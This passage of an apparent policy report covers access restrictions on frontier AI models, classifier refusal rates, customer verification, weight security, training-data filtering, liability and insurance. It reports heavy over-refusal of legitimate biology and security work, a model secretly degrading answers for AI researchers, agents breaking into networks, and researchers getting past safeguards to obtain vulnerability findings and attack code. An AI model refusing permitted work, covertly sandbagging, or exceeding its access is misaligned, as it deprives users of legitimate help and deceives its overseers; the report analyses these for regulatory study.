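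The example also assumes that every blocked user applies. If the form is so tedious that only a tenth of the harmless users apply, 45,100 of them stay blocked. Malicious users have more reason to persist, and if they all apply, the break-even figure falls to about $460,000. A tedious application process can therefore make the scheme worse even if its decisions are accurate.

### Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5

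In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had about 50 members before Anthropic expanded it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that flagged requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the hacking restrictions.

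Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of forbidden abilities, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The company says it probably can't prevent such techniques completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch.

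Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the ban on foreign users described in the last section, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. A developer that had already verified its users might have kept many of them connected.

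Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. The benefit was probably small, because when Anthropic repeated the tests on less capable models, several could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

### How often the filters block harmless work

Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers, who encountered the safeguards far more often.

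| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with any switch to the weaker model, at launch (Anthropic) | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' test tasks that switched | About 8% |
| Tasks refused on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks | About 35% |
| Biology and hacking questions refused in Vals AI's tests | Nearly 100% |
| Change in biology switches after the August update (Anthropic) | Down about 85% |
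| Change in hacking interventions per coding session with Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Down about 60% |

The first and fourth lines are compatible because a low average across all users can hide an almost total block on one profession. Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

The later improvements are real but come partly from changes in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that hacking interventions fell partly because the company now lets the public model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The August biology update mostly helped people with everyday health and classroom questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable "isn't yet usable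 for professional biology research and drug development".

These numbers include both correct and mistaken blocks, so none of them is a true false-positive rate. They also don't measure how many dangerous requests got through. A company could reach the same 85% reduction by making its classifier more accurate or by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no miss rate.

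The published figures on computing cost come from Anthropic's research on narrower filters that block weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A redesigned version in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added about 1% to the cost and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If Fable's filters cost about as much to run, the computing cost is trivial, and nearly all the burden of the restriction falls on the people it wrongly blocks. The size of that burden depends mostly on how broad a subject the developer decides to block.

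### Complaints from researchers

Biologists had the most obvious reason to complain, because the launch version diverted most requests in their field. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". At launch, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. In August, it said that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme.

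Security researchers complain that they have to prove themselves before doing ordinary parts of their job. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post, compares Anthropic's programme with banks' customer checks, in that the company ties an identity to the account, looks for unusual activity and examines risky customers more closely. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect frequent switches even during routine security work. It adds that a file or search result the model reads can trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

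Fable 5 also gave worse answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing frontier language models. After AI researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", the company withdrew the hidden limits (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It now tells users when it switches such requests to a weaker model.

This episode matters for regulation because a hidden restriction can corrupt research. A scientist who unknowingly receives a deliberately poor answer may publish it, when an open refusal would have let them use another tool. The subject of the restriction is also suspect because a developer has commercial reasons to hinder people building rival models, whatever its safety reasons.

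Monitoring can deter legitimate users. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their requests to Fable 5 for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions under that condition. Anthropic has since developed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, it lets eligible companies use Fable without having their requests kept.

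### Who gets through the check

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
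| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

This design applies the most scrutiny to the users who could do the most damage if approved. An individual applying for the lowest tier shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for the middle tier must also confirm that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

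Small operators find it harder to qualify. A security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Independent researchers can't apply for the middle tier, however skilled they are. These requirements are sensible signs of honesty, but they also favour established applicants, so the check will sometimes exclude talented newcomers.

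OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provide more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised model, to American and British government testers so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

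A verified account is valuable to a thief. Since September, individual members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access program have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose the extra abilities. The requirement is a minor nuisance for most professionals, and it protects against account theft, which an identity check at enrolment can't prevent.

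For biology, both companies rely more on institutions. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with the company. It asks applicants about their channels for reporting misconduct and their controls against dishonest staff, questions that a university can answer much more easily than a start-up with four employees. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, which excluded vaccine laboratories and hospital defenders in the rest of the world.

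Neither company has published how many harmless applicants it turns away or how many malicious ones it admits. Regulators therefore lack real values for the two numbers they most need, which the example sets at 98% and 20%.

### Open weights and stolen weights

Filters and customer checks work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so they offer no protection if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

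Epoch AI estimated a lag of four to 14 months for Chinese models. If that lag held for hacking, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August 2026 and June 2027, though a sudden jump in ability could take longer to match. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report, was made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights.

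Tiered access therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. Glasswing's purpose was sound because its members could find and repair flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. Withholding biological abilities helps less unless governments use the extra months to strengthen DNA screening and other physical controls. Restrictions should also expire once anyone can download a model with the same ability. After that, blocking the ability in a commercial model mostly burdens honest users, although it may still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves.

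Theft of a model's weights could suddenly end the delay gained by restricting access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professional working alone | Up to $10,000 |
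| 3 | Criminal gang or dishonest employee | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency, routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state hacking agency, top priority | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies. Its more urgent recommendations are simpler. They include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of employees who can access them. These measures slow the developer's researchers somewhat but take nothing away from customers.

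If a developer withholds an ability because a criminal gang might use it, security below level 3 makes little sense, since the gang could steal the model's weights. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't require a particular level. A legislature could require level 3 for any model with restricted abilities, and level 4 when a hostile government would gain a great deal from stealing the weights.

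### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A safeguard built into a model's weights would remain in place if the weights were published or stolen. Training a finished model to refuse isn't enough, because retraining can undo it, so some researchers have tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering documents about biological threats out of training data. They searched the data for related terms, used a classifier to decide which matching documents to remove, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

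To test how long filtering would keep the models ignorant of biological threats, researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models still resisted learning the material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training run, had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

The result is limited because the models were far smaller than frontier models and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not success in making one. Filtering also affects only what the model remembers, so a filtered model can still reason about dangerous information that somebody gives it. Filtering therefore offers less protection against an expert who already has the relevant documents than against a novice.

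Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data cut a model's above-chance score on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, without noticeable harm to its other abilities. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and passages instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better on larger models. For their largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000.

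Using medicine as the stand-in makes the drawback of filtering easy to see, because a model without knowledge of virology is useless to a virologist. A company that sells access through its own servers can give virologists access to this knowledge while withholding it from the public. A company that publishes weights has to give everyone the same model, so filtering suits it much better, and virologists can use a commercial service instead. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

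### What a regulator should require

A law could prescribe a method, such as requiring every developer to use classifiers and check passports. Compliance would be easy to inspect, but the requirements would become outdated. Anthropic replaced its hacking classifier within a month of Fable's launch and rewrote its biology rules within two months. A law that fixed the original designs would have kept the biology rules that biologists found unusable.

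Requiring an outcome works better if the law sets two targets. A developer that only has to stop dangerous requests can comply by blocking all of biology. The regulator should therefore also limit how many legitimate requests the developer blocks, and measure this among professionals in the affected field instead of all users. In NIST's tests of DNA screening software, suppliers already have to clear harmless sequences as well as flag dangerous ones. For AI, a public body could keep a secret, regularly updated set of dangerous and legitimate requests, have experts try to defeat the safeguards for a fixed number of hours, and publish the rates at which dangerous requests get through and legitimate ones are blocked. Developers would have to allow these tests and not keep the questions.

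A few measures are still cheap enough for regulators to require directly. A developer should tell users when it has blocked a request or switched models, protect verified accounts against theft, and keep records of how people use the restricted capabilities.

The third option is to require developers to offer access to legitimate researchers. An unlimited duty would be dangerous, because a developer that feared a lawsuit over every refusal would admit doubtful applicants. A narrower duty could require developers to publish their criteria and decide within a fixed time, and to provide the reasons and outside appeal suggested earlier for gatekeepers. Anthropic can currently withdraw access at its sole discretion. It lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, but that does not replace an independent appeal. The duty should include a route for small laboratories and independent researchers,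 perhaps with a university or professional body vouching for them.

A shared credential would cut the cost further. If five developers each checked the same 50,000 researchers at $20 per check, they would spend $5 million. Checking each researcher only once would cost $1 million and spare each of them four applications. DNA suppliers could also accept the credential. But one mistaken approval would give someone access everywhere the credential is accepted, so the most dangerous tier should keep a separate review.

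None of these duties helps if a developer publishes the weights of a model that has the dangerous ability. The regulator has to act before release, and should require the developer to test the model, including after outside experts have tried to retrain it, and to publish the weights only if the ability is missing or already widely available. Most open-weight models would pass easily, and the small firms and academics who depend on them would notice no difference.

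## Liability, insurance and legal protection for safety research

A regulator that requires a filter or a customer check has to know which precautions work. Liability doesn't depend on that knowledge, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to find the cheapest precautions itself. It also has a reason to keep adding them until the next one would cost more than the damages it would prevent. Suppose an extra week of testing costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected damages, while a second week costs the same and prevents only $1 million. The developer will test for only one extra week, which is also the best choice for society.

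### Why lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when this incentive fails. One reason it can fail is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and could cut the chance to 0.1% by spending $500 million on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent $900 million of expected harm, but how much they save the developer depends on its assets.

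| Developer's assets | Expected damages avoided | Gain or loss from buying the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $900 million | +$400 million |
| $56 billion | $504 million | +$4 million |
| $20 billion | $180 million | −$320 million |
| $1 billion | $9 million | −$491 million |

The developer with $20 billion is better off taking the risk. A few technology giants could pay for a $100 billion disaster, but none could pay for a pandemic as bad as Covid-19.

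Japanese law held TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for nuclear damage and required it to carry ¥120 billion of cover. After the 2011 accident, compensation ran to trillions of yen, and the government took control of the company in 2012 to keep it going.

Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude who had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. After an AI-assisted epidemic, investigators would have to find the attacker and then determine how much an AI model had helped. If the attacker had used three models and a textbook, each developer could argue that the other sources would have been enough.

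Shavell also worried that a lawsuit may come too late or never. A start-up that expects to either dominate its market or fail within five years has little reason to fear a judgment ten years away. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together.

These weaknesses matter much less for moderate accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim and the developer were known within weeks, and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage.

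### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what reasonable care means for a new technology. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries the tiger causes. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how carefully to release it.

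Supporters of developer liability argue that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a model state bill that only frontier developers control the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to their business customers.

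Evidence from small aircraft suggests that placing all the liability on the manufacturer can make accidents more likely. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes once the planes were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. An electricity company that lets an AI agent change live equipment should therefore keep some of the liability.

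Liability can also reduce useful work by other firms. After lawsuits over medical implants in the early 1990s, some plastics suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) estimated that implant patenting fell by roughly a third. AI developers supply far more industries than those suppliers did. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer liable for a hospital's mistakes might prefer to sell the medical service itself so that it can control how staff use the model.

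Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but a developer still can't pay more than it has.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, with punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Because a developer could not afford the damages after an actual catastrophe, it would pay for that risk in advance.

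Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network and does $2 million of damage. A court finds that the break-in had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The developer could have paid only $20 billion of that, leaving $80 billion unpaid. The developer would therefore owe one ten-thousandth of $80 billion, or $8 million, in punitive damages, as well as the $2 million.

The calculation depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the court chose 1 in 1,000 instead, the punitive damages would be $80 million, or 40 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. His proposal would probably need new legislation, but legislation couldn't remove the constitutional limit.

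It also gives developers a reason to hide near misses, which undermines the incident reporting discussed earlier. A legislature could waive the punitive part for developers that report promptly and fully, while preserving victims' right to compensation.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

Insurance can increase the money available to pay damages if a developer is liable. If the developer with $20 billion had to buy another $36 billion of cover, and the insurer based the premium on the actual risk, the savings from lower premiums would be just enough to pay for the safeguards in the example.

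The US nuclear industry covers accident liability with private insurance and a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor site buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damages.

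The pool gives each operator a financial interest in the other operators' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Arbel describes it in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) as an example of a safety culture that came before the regulations. The operators' mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

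AI developers could form a similar pool. If eight developers each promised up to $10 billion after a disaster, victims could claim up to $80 billion. But eight developers would spread the risk far less than the 95 reactors in the nuclear pool do, and a common flaw could affect several developers at once. Utilities rarely compete for customers, so they can inspect each other's plants without much worry about secrets, while AI developers would have to let rivals examine their most valuable research or hire an outside inspector.

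The nuclear liability cap is also a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above $16 billion. A cap for AI would bring back the original problem, because developers would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents by charging more for riskier customers. Michigan used to run a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, and it charged owners without regard to how risky their tanks were. When the fund closed, owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

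Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that such successes are less common than enthusiasts suppose. An insurer that pays for research into prevention can't easily stop its competitors from using the results. It can also protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or excluding a risk, neither of which necessarily makes anyone safer. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, found that insurance against hacking had not yet improved companies' security as much as its supporters had hoped.

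For an insurer, the risks of AI are more like those of hacking than those of leaking fuel tanks. An insurer can look up a tank's age and compare it with thousands of past leaks, but it has no record of AI catastrophes and can learn little about next year's model from last year's. One fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Many insurers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A few specialists do insure AI risks. Armilla began selling cover for losses from faulty chatbots through Lloyd's of London in 2025. That October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300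 million would cover only 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

A law that required $36 billion of insurance coverage would in practice stop any developer that couldn't find an insurer to provide it. A much smaller requirement, perhaps $500 million, could be useful if it made insurers inspect developers' controls, but experience with cyber insurance gives little reason to expect much benefit.

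### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration favours liability over new rules, at least in principle. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, without specifying a penalty. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

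The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That wording suits a break-in by a runaway agent, but it less clearly covers a model that helps a terrorist as instructed, because the user intended the model's action. The draft also includes civil penalties, which can apply even when no victim can sue.

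The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan drafted in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules.

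In November the White House task force recommended reducing liability for companies that voluntarily report cyber weaknesses and incidents in good faith, urging agencies to give them at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a CSIS summary, describes this as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) instead calls it leniency for AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

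A hospital that fears a fine may hide a break-in, so protecting it should bring in useful information and do little harm. But protecting the developer whose agent broke in would give it less reason to prevent the next attack. The CSIS version fits better with the task force's meeting of 12 November, where participants discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

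The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. It expires in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would extend it through fiscal year 2035. Renewing it would help defenders warn each other at little cost.

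*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a RAND study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, surveyed 24 US-based experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more doubtful about feasibility over the three rounds. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated compulsory audits and standards among the least promising.

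Uuk and colleagues' experts, by contrast, ranked outside audits near the top. They assumed a well-enforced law, while RAND's experts also judged whether such a law was likely. RAND collected its answers in January and February 2025, before the state laws and the break-ins of 2026, so its findings on feasibility may be out of date.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

Some rules reduce risk by removing legal obstacles to safety research. An independent researcher who tries to make a model misbehave usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company can close the researcher's account and might sue under laws against hacking or bypassing copy protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these risks deter useful tests. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that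 its model could reproduce scenes from films.

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also ask them not to suspend these researchers' accounts. An independent body, such as a university, would decide who qualifies for this second protection, so that a company can't limit it to friendly researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

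Company policies protect only some safety research. Many technology companies promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but getting a model to explain a dangerous experiment may not count as finding one. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to after a model's release, provided the evaluators act responsibly. That promise doesn't cover researchers the company never approved.

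The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for problems other than security. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to create a copyright exemption for AI testers, after the Copyright Office concluded that the testers' difficulties came mostly from the platforms' terms of service.

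A statute could close these gaps at little cost, because it would mainly remove companies' power to punish people who help find their mistakes. Romanosky and colleagues list safe harbours for researchers among the improvements possible soon.

A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so legal protection should depend on conduct that a court can check. Researchers would have to avoid other people's systems and data, report what they find to the developer promptly, and withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer could still block dangerous answers, and researchers who wanted access to them would have to pass the customer check described in the last section. A time limit on secrecy, perhaps 90 days, would stop a company from suppressing a report.

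### Rewards for safer developers

Governments can also pay for safety. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, prizes, and preference in government purchasing for developers that show leadership in safety. He argues that even rich companies respond to such incentives, which affect how they spend each additional dollar. By his account, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but later left the team with 1–2%.

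Safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests mostly track a model's general ability, so a company could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. He thinks audits can control this and the sums are too small to be worth an elaborate fraud.

His proposed tax credit for customers could be expensive. If businesses spent $100 billion a year on certified AI services, a 10% credit would cost the government $10 billion, or 250 times the $40 million audit fund considered earlier. Much of that money would go to customers who would have bought the same service without the credit.

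Arbel also cites a US workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But the programme admits only workplaces that already have good safety records, so the comparison doesn't show that membership reduced injuries.

Favouring safer developers in government purchasing costs less, because the government is buying AI anyway, but it still needs a way to tell which developers are safer. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a federal blueprint for basing its purchasing requirement on test methods that don't yet exist. Until they do, an agency could favour developers for things it can verify, such as completed audits, secure model weights and a safe harbour for testers.

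The most controversial reward is protection from lawsuits. The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would limit developers' liability if they publish information about their training data and tests (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body certified them.

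Protecting certified developers from lawsuits may shield negligence. Suppose a certified developer discovers a new danger a month after its inspection. As in the opening example, a week of testing would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm. But if victims can't sue, the developer saves nothing by testing. The problem is worse if the developer chose its own certifier.

A weaker reward for certification avoids most of these problems. Certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn with evidence that the developer ignored a known danger. It could instead protect the developer only from punitive damages. In either case, a developer that concealed an incident would lose the protection.
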